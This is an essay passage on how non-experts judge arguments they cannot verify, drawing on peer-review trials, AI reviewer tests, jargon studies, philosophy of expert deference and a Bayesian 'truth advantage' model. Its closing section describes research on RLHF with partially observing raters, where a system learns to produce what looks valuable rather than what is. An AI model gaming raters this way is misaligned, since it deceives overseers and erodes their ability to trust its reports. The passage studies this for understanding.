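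On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, those who studied at home found 3.14, and those who attended the workshop found 2.96. Training therefore helped them find about one more error. Six months after training, the difference was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for performance on the first paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of four trials, found no overall effect of training on the quality of reviews, though the results varied a good deal.

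These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who has found enough flaws to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One participant in a *BMJ* experiment recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if anyone wanted a fuller list.

The reviewers' recommendations were better than their lists of errors. Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers were poor enough to reject. For the second paper, 76 per cent of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 92 per cent of those who had studied at home. A similar gap remained on the third paper. But no reviewer received a sound paper, so the trial can't show whether training made people better at telling good papers from bad or partly just made them harsher. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test for AI reviewers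 that avoids this problem by including a clean copy of every paper.

Most of the newer experiments test AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 systems or versions of systems between March and June 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. These results look much better than those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but the papers and errors were different and no human reviewed the same material. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments about things other than the planted errors were right.

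All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried several measures and reported the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would have asked about the missing statement, but that seems optimistic given how reviewers have done in the other experiments.

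### Outside the field

The *BMJ* trial used papers on medical records and communication, subjects that concern every kind of doctor, so the reviewers weren't far outside their expertise. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses "epistemic trespassers", people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. A standard example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made confident and mostly mistaken claims about what vitamin C could cure.

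Ballantyne points out that each field has its own evidence and methods for assessing it, and a trespasser from another field may lack either or both. He may also be unable to tell what he is missing, because that would take some of the knowledge he lacks. Success in his own field can make this worse, since he is used to being right. Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually be less confident than they are, unless they have good reason to think that their skills carry over or that the evidence they haven't seen wouldn't change their minds.

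The mathematicians in Weber's study showed some of this modesty. One said that in analysis, his own field, he had "a big bag of examples and counterexamples" and could sense whether an argument was going to work, but in number theory he didn't trust his intuition and checked every step. Another said he would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar field.

They also did fairly well. They rejected every badly flawed argument, but were less sure about a correct published proof concerning odd perfect numbers. Four accepted it, three couldn't decide, and one thought it was probably valid but wanted more time. When they were out of their depth, they mostly suspended judgment. But number theory at this level is close to what every mathematician learned as a student, and a reader who can't follow a step in a proof usually knows that she can't, whereas a chemist reading a plausible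 claim about vitamins has no similar sign that she is out of her depth.

Experts can be much less competent in fields far from their own. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, scientists did far worse outside their own fields than inside them, even though they could search the web. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found a much smaller difference in forecasting. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to make forecasts inside and outside their specialities, and the specialists were hardly more accurate than the outsiders. But forecasting is different from judging an argument, and the most likely explanation is that even specialists knew little that would help them predict such events.

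Many questions also belong to more than one field, so a reader can be an expert on one part of a paper and not on another. A cardiologist reviewing a drug trial knows the disease but may know little about statistics. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that a background in statistics or epidemiology predicts better-rated reviews, and gaps like the cardiologist's are probably one reason. A statistician with no medical training might notice that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way but miss that they had chosen the wrong dose.

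Calling someone an expert is therefore not very informative unless we say on what question. A cardiologist can reject the claim that an anticoagulant will restore Mr Lee's normal heartbeat, but she might want a statistician's opinion on whether the trials of the drug were sound, and a neurologist's on when, if ever, it would be safe to give it to a man who has just had a bleed in his brain.

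## What do people do with an argument they cannot check, and what should they do?

Suppose Mr Lee's daughter has to help decide about his treatment. One doctor wants to start an anticoagulant at once to prevent a stroke, and another wants to wait because of the bleed in his brain. She can follow both arguments but can't check them. A cardiologist who was unsure about part of this would ask a neurologist, but the daughter doesn't know enough to judge any of it.

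People who cannot check an argument often judge it by how it is presented or who presents it. Some don't realise that they lack the knowledge to evaluate the argument, so they judge it for themselves. Philosophers since Plato have asked what people should do instead.

### Graphs and jargon

A reader who knows a little about science might reasonably take a graph as a sign that a text is reliable. *Comprehending conflicting science-related texts* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which psychologists and students rated how "hard" seven disciplines were, from sociology to physics. The ratings correlated at 0.97 with the share of space graphs took up in each discipline's journals.

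Isberner and colleagues tested whether graphs make a text more believable. Their participants were 77 students, mostly of psychology, who knew little about biofuels or mobile phone radiation. Each student read two articles on opposite sides of a dispute about one of these topics. One article had two graphs and the other had two tables. The graphs and tables added nothing to the argument. For example, one graph showed how many people said they couldn't live without their mobile phones. The students then said which statements from each article they found plausible.

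Graphs made no overall difference to how plausible students found the statements, but their effect depended on how much students knew about the topic and about scientific graphs. The researchers estimated that more experienced students found 78 per cent of the statements plausible with graphs and 74 per cent with tables, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced students found 69 per cent plausible with graphs and 77 per cent with tables, a statistically significant difference. Isberner and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar graphs may have made the article harder for these students to read. The study is therefore weak evidence that graphs persuade anyone, though it suggests that readers have to learn to associate graphs with science before graphs can impress them.

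The evidence on jargon is stronger. Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. One circular explanation was that some sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can result in visible light. Adding jargon to explanations like this, such as a phrase about colliding "charged leptons", made them more satisfying by about 0.7 points on average. Adding jargon did not make complete explanations, which set out each step, any more satisfying, and people found them less satisfying when jargon replaced ordinary words.

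People could tell that the circular explanations had gaps, but they assumed that the jargon filled them, even when the researchers had invented the terms, such as "dryholysis". They rated the explanations with jargon lower once they had to explain the phenomenon themselves.

### Easy reading

Jargon can remind readers that they don't know the subject. In several of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, it made people more willing to defer to experts. Simple language can have the opposite effect. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) found in two experiments that easy scientific arguments persuaded laypeople more than difficult ones. The easy arguments also left people more confident in their own judgment and less inclined to ask an expert.

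*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment in which the same thing happened with real articles. The researchers asked 73 German adults to help an imaginary friend decide whether, for example, eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles written for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The participants agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and felt less need to consult an expert about them.

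What readers already believe also matters. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) tested 43 students who firmly believed that people are causing climate change. The students read two texts that attributed climate change to a human cause, such as methane emissions, and two that attributed it to a natural one, such as the sun. In each pair, one text used plain words and the other used many technical terms. Students' trust in their own judgment averaged 3.95 out of 7 after the plain texts and 3.28 after the technical ones. Their wish to consult an expert averaged 4.28 after the plain texts and 4.63 after the technical ones.

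These differences came from the texts that agreed with what the students already believed. When a text contradicted their beliefs, easy wording did not make them more confident or more likely to agree. Either difficult wording or a clash with their beliefs seems to have been enough to make them cautious. Neither is present when a novice reads a plainly written article on a subject she has no beliefs about.

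*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) tested an explicit warning in an experiment with 179 students, who watched simple and technical video summaries of psychology studies. Students found the simple summaries more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and felt better able to evaluate the studies after watching them (3.52 against 3.11). About half of the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining this bias, but it made no difference.

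These results do not show that simple writing makes people sure of themselves. An average of 3.52 is below the middle of the scale, and the simple videos did not make students significantly readier to decide without more information. Simple writing is not always more persuasive either, since the same paper cites studies in which texts with references and details of methods seemed more credible. The danger is that a sentence about a difficult subject can be easy to read but false, such as "Anticoagulants restore a normal heartbeat."

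Showing people what they don't know may work better than a general warning. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports that people gave economists' views on economic issues no more weight than the general public's. They gave the economists' views more weight after being shown gaps in their own knowledge, even when the gaps had nothing to do with economics.

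### Impressive credentials

People who do notice that an argument is beyond them often judge the speaker instead, which is called source vigilance. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors one of four versions of an hour-long trial video. The plaintiff said that exposure to chemicals called PCBs at work had given him cancer, and a biochemist testified for him.

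In two of the four versions, the biochemist spoke plainly about liver disease, and in the other two he used terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". He had either prestigious degrees and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. The expert for the defence always had impressive credentials and spoke technically.

| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors siding with the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
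|---|---|---|
| Technical, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Each group had only 12 to 16 people, so the difference in verdicts after technical testimony comes down to a few votes and could easily be chance, although Cooper and colleagues report it as significant. The jurors' probability estimates are better evidence that credentials mattered when the testimony was technical. When the testimony was plain, the differences were not significant.

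Jurors averaged about 7 out of 10 on a test of what the witnesses had said, and technical language did not lower their scores. They evidently took in many of the facts, so their difficulty was probably in deciding how much those facts proved.

Giving some weight to a witness's career is reasonable. But the defence had an equally well-qualified expert who disagreed, and an estimate of 96 per cent is far higher than the biochemist's credentials could justify.

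### Plato's doctors

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetorician Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to take medicine or undergo surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He says that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly to be chosen as a doctor, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to accept that the orator, who knows nothing about medicine, is more persuasive about health than the doctor only when the audience knows nothing about it either.

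The patients Gorgias persuaded presumably benefited, because his brother's advice was good. But he could have used the same skill to talk them into a useless operation, so his success in persuading them was no evidence that they needed surgery.

People who cannot judge a medical argument could try to judge the doctor instead, but that seems to require knowing medicine too. In the *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a layman could tell a real doctor from a quack. The layman would have to find out whether the supposed doctor's statements about health were true and his treatments correct, and only someone who knows medicine can do that.

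Mr Lee's daughter can assess the doctors rather than their arguments by finding out where each doctor trained, what their colleagues think of them and how their patients have fared. This evidence is fallible, but she doesn't need to know medicine to use it. Socrates's view implies that assessing the doctors wouldn't help her, but he considers only direct tests of a doctor's medical knowledge.

### Relying on someone else's reasons

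The philosopher John Hardwig gave the best-known modern defence of deferring to experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if the daughter has good reason to believe that a neurologist has good reasons for waiting, then she has good reason to believe that waiting is right, even if she doesn't know those reasons and wouldn't understand them. He concluded that it can therefore be rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

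Scientists depend on one another in the same way. In *Assessing Expert Claims*, Battersby recounts Hardwig's point that a major physics experiment may involve thirty to fifty physicists, none of whom could carry out more than a few of the operations. If it were irrational to believe something on trust, none of them could rationally believe the result of their own experiment.

John Locke had taken the opposite view in the seventeenth century. Battersby quotes his remark that "we may as rationally hope to see with other Men's Eyes" as to know things through other people's understanding. Locke thought a borrowed opinion was not knowledge, even if it happened to be true.

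Battersby proposes, as a compromise, that experts should have to explain themselves, as they do in court, so that laypeople can understand their claims and choose between experts who disagree. Explanations help laypeople understand, but novices find it difficult to choose between them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see the flaws in research. Battersby also says that people can easily invent plausible explanations that fail when tested, and that we know our teachers' explanations are correct only because the source is credible. So much of a layperson's reason for believing even a good explanation is still trust in its source.

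### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig's argument offers limited help to the daughter because her two doctors disagree. Alvin Goldman examined this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use.

| Evidence | What the daughter could ask | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and their replies to each other | Can the first doctor answer the point about bleeding? | A ready answer may only show skill in debate |
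| Agreement from other experts | What would other doctors do? | They may all be repeating one person's view |
| Assessments of the experts by others, including credentials | Which of them is qualified in treating strokes? | She has to trust whoever did the assessing |
| Interests and biases | Does either doctor take money from the drug's maker? | A disinterested doctor can still be wrong |
| Track records | How did their earlier patients do? | Good doctors may get the most difficult patients |

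Goldman thought that a novice could learn something from a debate without being able to judge the premises. If the second doctor says that the trials left out people who had just had a brain bleed, and the first keeps changing the subject, the daughter has some reason to favour the second. But the first doctor may just be bad at arguing, and a skilled speaker like Gorgias would have had an answer ready whether or not it was true.

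How much weight agreement among experts deserves depends partly on whether they reached their views independently. Suppose each doctor is right 80 per cent of the time on questions like this, and the daughter starts with no idea of the answer. After one doctor gives his opinion, the odds are 4 to 1 that he is right. If a second doctor independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

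Suppose instead that the other doctor would agree with the first no matter what the first said. He is then as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, so the odds remain 4 to 1, even if a hundred more such doctors agree. Most real colleagues are somewhere in between. A colleague who would agree with the first doctor 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong raises the odds to about 6 to 1. So the daughter should ask how the other doctors reached their view as well as how many of them hold it.

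Goldman suggested that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, because a novice who can't judge a claim when it is made can sometimes check it later. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will be, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer was right. Medicine offers fewer such clear tests. If Mr Lee doesn't have a stroke, his daughter won't know whether he would have had one on the other treatment.

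### Where only experts can recognise experts

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. This happens when novices have no test of their own for expertise and the field isn't linked to another one that has such a test. Theoretical physics is not an island, because engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether their machines work. Nguyen's main examples of islands are judgments about art and morality.

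A person who wants to improve her taste in music has to use the taste she already has to choose a critic to learn from. If her taste is bad, she may choose a bad critic because his opinions sound right to her. Learning from him makes her more confident in her mistakes, and she then uses her worsened taste to choose the next critic. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. The students who watched a one-sided video about spider silk, and then judged later texts by it, may have begun a similar process.

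Nguyen doesn't accept that finding experts in such fields is impossible, but he thinks people have the fewest ways of evaluating experts there, so depending on them is particularly risky. In these fields, the argument in the *Charmides* is close to right.

### Refusing to be argued out of a belief

Mr Lee's daughter had no view about anticoagulants to start with, but people also have to deal with arguments against things they already believe. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that it is often a mistake to become less confident because you can't find anything wrong with such an argument, although a common view is that you should. He thinks people can keep a belief, and still know that it is true, after spending time on an argument against it, finding every step convincing and failing to find a flaw.

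In some uncontroversial cases, people know that a conclusion is false even though they can't find the flaw in the argument for it. A reader who can't find the trick in a supposed proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that 1 doesn't equal 0. Similarly, someone at a magic show knows that a rabbit hasn't appeared from nowhere, even if she has no idea where it came from. Fantl extends the point to controversial questions in politics, religion and science. For example, he thinks that people can know there are no psychic powers without being able to fault statistical reviews of experiments that seem to show them.

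His reasoning depends on how likely the reader is to miss a flaw. A misleading statistical argument would often fool someone who has never studied statistics, so her failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a novice and an expert are each 95 per cent sure of something and read an argument against it. Each would find no fault in 80 per cent of sound arguments on the subject. The novice would also find no fault in 70 per cent of unsound ones, compared with only 5 per cent for the expert. If neither finds a fault in this argument, the novice's confidence should fall only to about 94 per cent, while the expert's should fall to about 54 per cent.

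On this view, people can be entitled to keep a belief because they know so little about the kind of argument they face against it. Fantl adds the condition that the belief must rest on something they are competent to judge. He also points out that a writer who explains both sides well gives readers some of the skills needed to assess the argument, which makes it harder for them to dismiss.

Scott Alexander found Velikovsky convincing, then found Velikovsky's critics convincing too. He similarly concluded that on such subjects he should keep his existing view, however convincing an argument seems. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", after "learned helplessness", the psychological term for giving up on escape following repeated failures. He applies it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

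Someone with no opinion about ancient Egypt, however, has no existing belief to keep. Alexander accepts what professors of archaeology say, so on this subject his policy amounts to deferring to experts and ignoring arguments that they are wrong.

### Protecting false beliefs

The main objection to this policy is that people with false beliefs can follow it too. A follower of Velikovsky could tell an Egyptologist that he can't find the flaw in her argument but isn't an expert, so his failure means little. Someone who wrongly thinks a vaccine is dangerous could say the same to a doctor. Fantl begins his book with a passage in which Bertrand Russell says the world almost always has too little open-mindedness. Advice to hold firm seems likely to reduce it further.

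Fantl defends people who know that they are right, so his defence doesn't apply to Velikovsky's follower, whose belief is false. This distinction is of little practical use, because the follower thinks that he knows.

Fantl's condition about competence gives a better reply. If a follower of Velikovsky can't judge an Egyptologist's argument about royal names and dates, he couldn't judge Velikovsky's either. His incompetence is a reason to distrust the argument that convinced him, and once he admits this, he should defer to historians or suspend judgment. A person who rejects the proof that 1 equals 0 doesn't have this problem, because she understands 1 and 0 perfectly well.

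This reply works less well for beliefs that people absorbed from those around them. Suppose a woman grew up among people who distrust doctors. She can reasonably say that she never relied on a clever argument, and the people she trusts most will confirm what she thinks. Arguments won't persuade her if she follows the policy, and deferring won't help if she has learned to trust the wrong people. Her best chance of correcting the belief may be evidence she can see for herself, such as neighbours recovering after a treatment she had thought harmful.

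### The price of each policy

Deferring and holding firm can both lead people to accept falsehoods and reject truths, but in different proportions. Suppose a novice hears 100 arguments for surprising claims. Twenty are sound, and the other 80 are unsound arguments for false claims. She can find no fault in 18 of the sound ones and 56 of the unsound ones. A real expert would accept 18 of the sound arguments but only four of the unsound ones. In the last row, half of the people she takes for experts are assumed to be quacks, who endorse arguments at random.

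| Policy | Truths missed (of 20) | Falsehoods accepted (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe any argument she can't fault | 2 | 56 |
| Never change her mind | 20 | 0 |
| Follow a real expert | 2 | 4 |
| Follow supposed experts, half of them quacks | 6 | 22 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why deferring to experts is attractive when people can identify them, and how quickly the advantage shrinks when they can't. Quacks can also copy the signs that people use to recognise experts. In four experiments with between 382 and 605 people each, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) presented false claims about an invented virus or genetically modified food. People who trusted science were more likely to believe and pass on claims with scientific references than claims without them.

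The zero for never changing her mind is also misleading because it includes only new false beliefs. If she already disagreed with the 20 true claims, she will keep 20 old false beliefs.

The right policy also depends on where the arguments come from. Suppose 80 of the 100 were sound, as might be true of a good textbook. If she believed everything she couldn't fault, she would accept about 72 truths and 14 falsehoods. If she refused to change her mind, she would miss all 80 truths. Refusing therefore makes much more sense when the argument comes from a stranger with a theory than when it comes from a chemistry teacher.

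Even real experts are sometimes collectively wrong. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A lay reader in the 1950s who deferred to specialists would have been wrong about the continents but right about Egypt. If she had instead believed every book she couldn't find a mistake in, she might well have accepted both Wegener and Velikovsky.

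## How much of the truth's advantage is left when the judge knows little?

A judge who accepts nearly every sound argument is not much use if she also accepts nearly every unsound one. The truth advantage measures the difference:

truth advantage = P(accept given sound) − P(accept given unsound)

A judge's truth advantage is P(accept given sound), the share of sound arguments she accepts, minus P(accept given unsound), the share of unsound arguments she accepts. The imaginary novice accepted 18 of 20 sound arguments and 56 of 80 unsound ones, so her truth advantage is 0.90 − 0.70, or 0.20. The expert accepted only four of the 80 unsound arguments, so hers is 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85. A judge who accepted every argument would score zero, as would one who decided by coin toss, on average.

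Some of the experiments described earlier give figures for real people. Von der Mühlen's first-year psychology students accepted 81 per cent of strong arguments and 42 per cent of weak ones, which gives the strong arguments an advantage of 0.39. For the scientists, the advantage was 0.61. Inglis and Alcock's mathematics students accepted the real proof no more often than the argument for its converse.

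To know how much a judge's acceptance tells us, we need the ratio of the two probabilities as well as the difference. By Bayes' rule:

odds that an accepted argument is sound = odds beforehand × P(accept given sound) ÷ P(accept given unsound)

The novice is about 1.3 times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one, and the expert is 18 times as likely. With 20 sound arguments and 80 unsound ones, the odds that an argument is sound start at 1 to 4. The novice's acceptance improves them only to about 1 to 3, while the expert's improves them to 4.5 to 1. If a judge is equally likely to accept either kind, her acceptance is no evidence that an argument is sound, however sure she feels.

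Two judges can have the same advantage but very different ratios. Suppose one accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments and 55 per cent of unsound ones, while another accepts 36 per cent and 1 per cent. Both have an advantage of 0.35, but the lenient judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1.6, and the strict judge's multiplies them by 36. However, the strict judge also rejects 64 per cent of sound arguments.

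### What makes an argument strong

The same rule can measure how strong an argument is. In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), Hahn and Oaksford examined three supposed fallacies: arguing from ignorance, arguing in a circle, and the slippery slope. They showed that each has the same structure as some widely accepted arguments, and concluded that the bad examples are bad because of their content, not their form. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they developed this into a theory of how an argument's strength depends on its content.

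One argument from ignorance is that a drug doesn't harm the liver because no trial has found that it does. If the trials were large enough to detect harm 95 per cent of the time when there was any, and would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there was none, a clean result is 19 times as likely if the drug is harmless as if it is harmful, so the argument is strong. If the trials had the same false alarm rate but were so small that they would miss harm 90 per cent of the time, a clean result is only about 1.06 times as likely if the drug is harmless, and the argument is nearly worthless. Both arguments could be made in the same words, so a reader needs domain knowledge about how well such trials detect liver damage to tell them apart.

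On this view, even circular reasoning, which a careful novice can usually catch, is not always a fault. A physicist who takes a track in a cloud chamber as evidence of an electron is already assuming that electrons leave such tracks. That is reasonable if the assumption also explains many other observations, but a novice is unlikely to know whether it does.

The speaker's reliability matters too. According to Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source*, traditional accounts of argument ignore it, whereas a Bayesian account can include it. If the novice thinks there is an even chance that the doctor would report clean trials whatever the results, the ratio of 19 falls to about 1.9.

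People can use Bayes' rule to combine probabilities, but they have to get the right probabilities from somewhere else. A novice who wrongly believes that small trials nearly always detect liver damage should, given that belief, find the worthless argument convincing, so she could follow the rule perfectly and still end up confident of something false.

### Faults that survive selection

So far the unsound arguments have all been alike, but a judge with little domain knowledge finds some faults much more easily than others. The example below uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

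A hypothetical judge accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments. Half of the unsound arguments she hears have a fault she can see, and she accepts 20 per cent of these. The other half have a fault she cannot see, so they look sound to her and she accepts 90 per cent of them. She therefore accepts 55 per cent of unsound arguments overall, and her truth advantage is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, close to what the psychology students achieved.

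Of every 100 unsound arguments the judge is shown, half have visible faults and half have hidden ones. She accepts 10 with visible faults and 45 with hidden ones, so hidden faults make up 82 per cent of the mistakes she accepts. Suppose that people then imitate the arguments she accepted, so that 82 per cent of the next batch of unsound arguments have hidden faults.

| Round | Hidden faults among unsound arguments | Unsound arguments accepted | Truth advantage | Ratio |
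|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 0.35 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 0.03 | 1.04 |

The judge would still reject four out of five visible faults, but hardly any visible faults are left.

Selection improves the arguments at first. If half are sound initially and people imitate the ones the judge accepts, 62 per cent are sound after one round and 66 per cent after two. But the figure cannot rise above 67 per cent, because she accepts arguments with hidden faults as often as sound ones. Someone who tested her only once would find that she accepted sound arguments 1.64 times as often as unsound ones. If they assumed that this ratio would last, they would expect 92 per cent of the arguments to be sound after five rounds.

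The visible mistakes also served as a warning, because a reader who finds two on a page will probably be suspicious of the rest. After a few rounds of selection, the remaining falsehoods appear on pages without visible mistakes, so the reader no longer gets that warning.

The truth's advantage shrinks with each round if the judge finds arguments with hidden faults slightly more attractive than sound ones. This could easily happen, since a false explanation can be simpler than the true one. If the judge accepted 95 per cent of arguments with hidden faults and still 90 per cent of sound ones, the faulty arguments would outnumber the sound ones after 13 rounds, although they started out half as numerous.

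The illustration assumes that the judge never learns to see the hidden faults and that nothing else exposes them. The soldiers who passed on rumours in the Pacific were in a better position, because they soon found out which ones had been true. The illustration also assumes that the new unsound arguments resemble the ones she accepted. If half of them were new mistakes with the original mixture of faults, her advantage would settle at about 0.20 instead of vanishing. It doesn't assume that anyone intends to deceive her. Writers who sincerely believe what they write would produce the same drift if they kept whatever was well received last time.

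RLHF seems to fit these assumptions fairly well, since developers repeatedly adjust a system to make its answers more like those that raters approved. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real raters resemble this judge.

### When truth wins

The best evidence that truth can prevail among people who do not already know it comes from groups solving puzzles. In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out when a group will adopt a correct answer because a member can demonstrate it. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, list their four conditions:

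1. The members agree on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer.
2. They have enough information to work it out within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and motivation to demonstrate it.
4. The members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone presents it.

Levine and Smith say that relatively few tasks meet all four conditions for demonstrability, so it makes more sense to treat it as a matter of degree. In algebra, a group usually gets the answer if one member has it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". For vocabulary and general knowledge, two members usually need to have it. In mock juries, the larger faction tends to prevail.

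Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether good arguments are what persuades people. In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that one can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

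The researchers showed people an argument for each answer, both adapted from what earlier participants had written. Of 50 people who had said that one can't tell, 21 (42 per cent) changed their minds. The researchers asked other participants instead whether a married person was looking at another married person. The correct answer to this question is that one can't tell, because it depends on whether Linda is married. Of 26 people who gave that answer and then read the same arguments, only one switched to "yes".

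This is a rare case in which the same argument was sound for one group and unsound for another. The truth advantage was about 0.38, with a ratio of roughly 11, though the ratio could be inaccurate because so few people in the second group switched. The second group apparently resisted the argument because they noticed that it no longer worked. Being better at puzzles doesn't explain their resistance, since both groups had given the answer that comes to mind first.

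Discussion helped more than reading a single argument. Trouche and colleagues gave the original puzzle to 98 Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. Correct answers rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Of the groups they analysed, 11 had at least one member who started with the right answer. All 11 settled on that answer, and in five of them a single member convinced everyone else. In four of the 11, a member with the right answer was not the most confident person in the group.

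The researchers excluded another group, which did not settle on the right answer. Its members had argued that a widower, for instance, might count as neither married nor unmarried. Their sensible objection shows how easily the first of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions can fail, even for a puzzle three sentences long.

People also need to hear the arguments. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

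### When it doesn't

Trouche and colleagues also gave three arithmetic puzzles to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of them, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody had it. In the third, a collector buys a stamp for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. He makes 20 euros, but many people say 10, because they think he lost 10 when he bought the stamp back. On this puzzle the right answer prevailed in only 8 of 13 groups. The children who were right could do the sum, but Trouche and colleagues suspect they found it hard to explain what was wrong with the other answer.

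Levin and Druyan asked 13-year-olds a physics question that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and rotational speed, and discussing it made their answers less accurate. According to Trouche and colleagues, the children presumably lacked the concept of rotational speed, and the wrong answer may even have reflected a better grasp of the physics they did know. When nobody in a group has the necessary concept, members can offer sensible arguments for a false answer, and the others have good reason to accept them.

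Groups also have trouble with unsound arguments for conclusions they already favour. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024), Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked 239 Argentinian students, half of them working in groups, whether conclusions followed from their premises. The main difference was that groups were readier to accept arguments, whether valid or not. Individuals accepted 68 per cent of valid arguments and 26 per cent of invalid ones, while groups accepted 81 and 30 per cent. The truth advantage therefore rose from 0.43 to 0.52, but the ratio of the two acceptance rates stayed at about 2.7.

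When the conclusions were believable, discussion did not help people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Individuals accepted 84 per cent of the valid arguments and 39 per cent of the invalid ones, while groups accepted about 95 and 50 per cent. If everyone in a group finds a conclusion plausible, nobody has much reason to look for a fault. The analysis counted each group member separately even though the group gave a joint answer, so these differences are less certain than they look. A second experiment with 115 students found no reliable difference between individuals and groups on invalid arguments.

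### Why specialist questions are different

The Linda puzzle meets the conditions because solving it requires only the question and what any adult knows. Someone who has the answer can explain it in half a minute, and people who missed it can check each step themselves. In the terms of the illustration, nearly every fault becomes visible once someone points it out.

Whether Mr Lee should take an anticoagulant is a different kind of question. A cardiologist in the discussion may know the answer and be eager to explain it, but she and his daughter may not agree on what kind of evidence would settle it. They don't have the trials of the drug in front of them, and the daughter couldn't easily tell a good trial from a bad one if they did. If another doctor claims that the drug will restore a normal heartbeat, the cardiologist can identify the false premise, but the daughter will see only that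 two doctors disagree. To make the answer demonstrable to her, the cardiologist would first have to teach her a fair amount of medicine.

Truth can also win on concrete subjects. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (2018) reports an experiment in which 75 per cent of groups and 38 per cent of individuals correctly chose how emissions must change for atmospheric carbon dioxide levels to stabilise. The key idea is that a level keeps rising while more flows in than out, which anyone who has filled a bath can understand without training in climate science. An expert who can reduce a question to something this familiar can make it demonstrable, but many medical and historical questions depend on facts with no everyday equivalent.

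### Raters who see only part of what happened

A judge can also miss a fault because she never saw it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF does when raters see only part of what an AI system did. For example, a system that installs software may run many commands while the rater sees only a log.

In one model of RLHF, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened from what she can see, and scores the system's behaviour by the average value she expects it to have. RLHF therefore trains the system to do what looks most valuable to her, which may not be what is most valuable.

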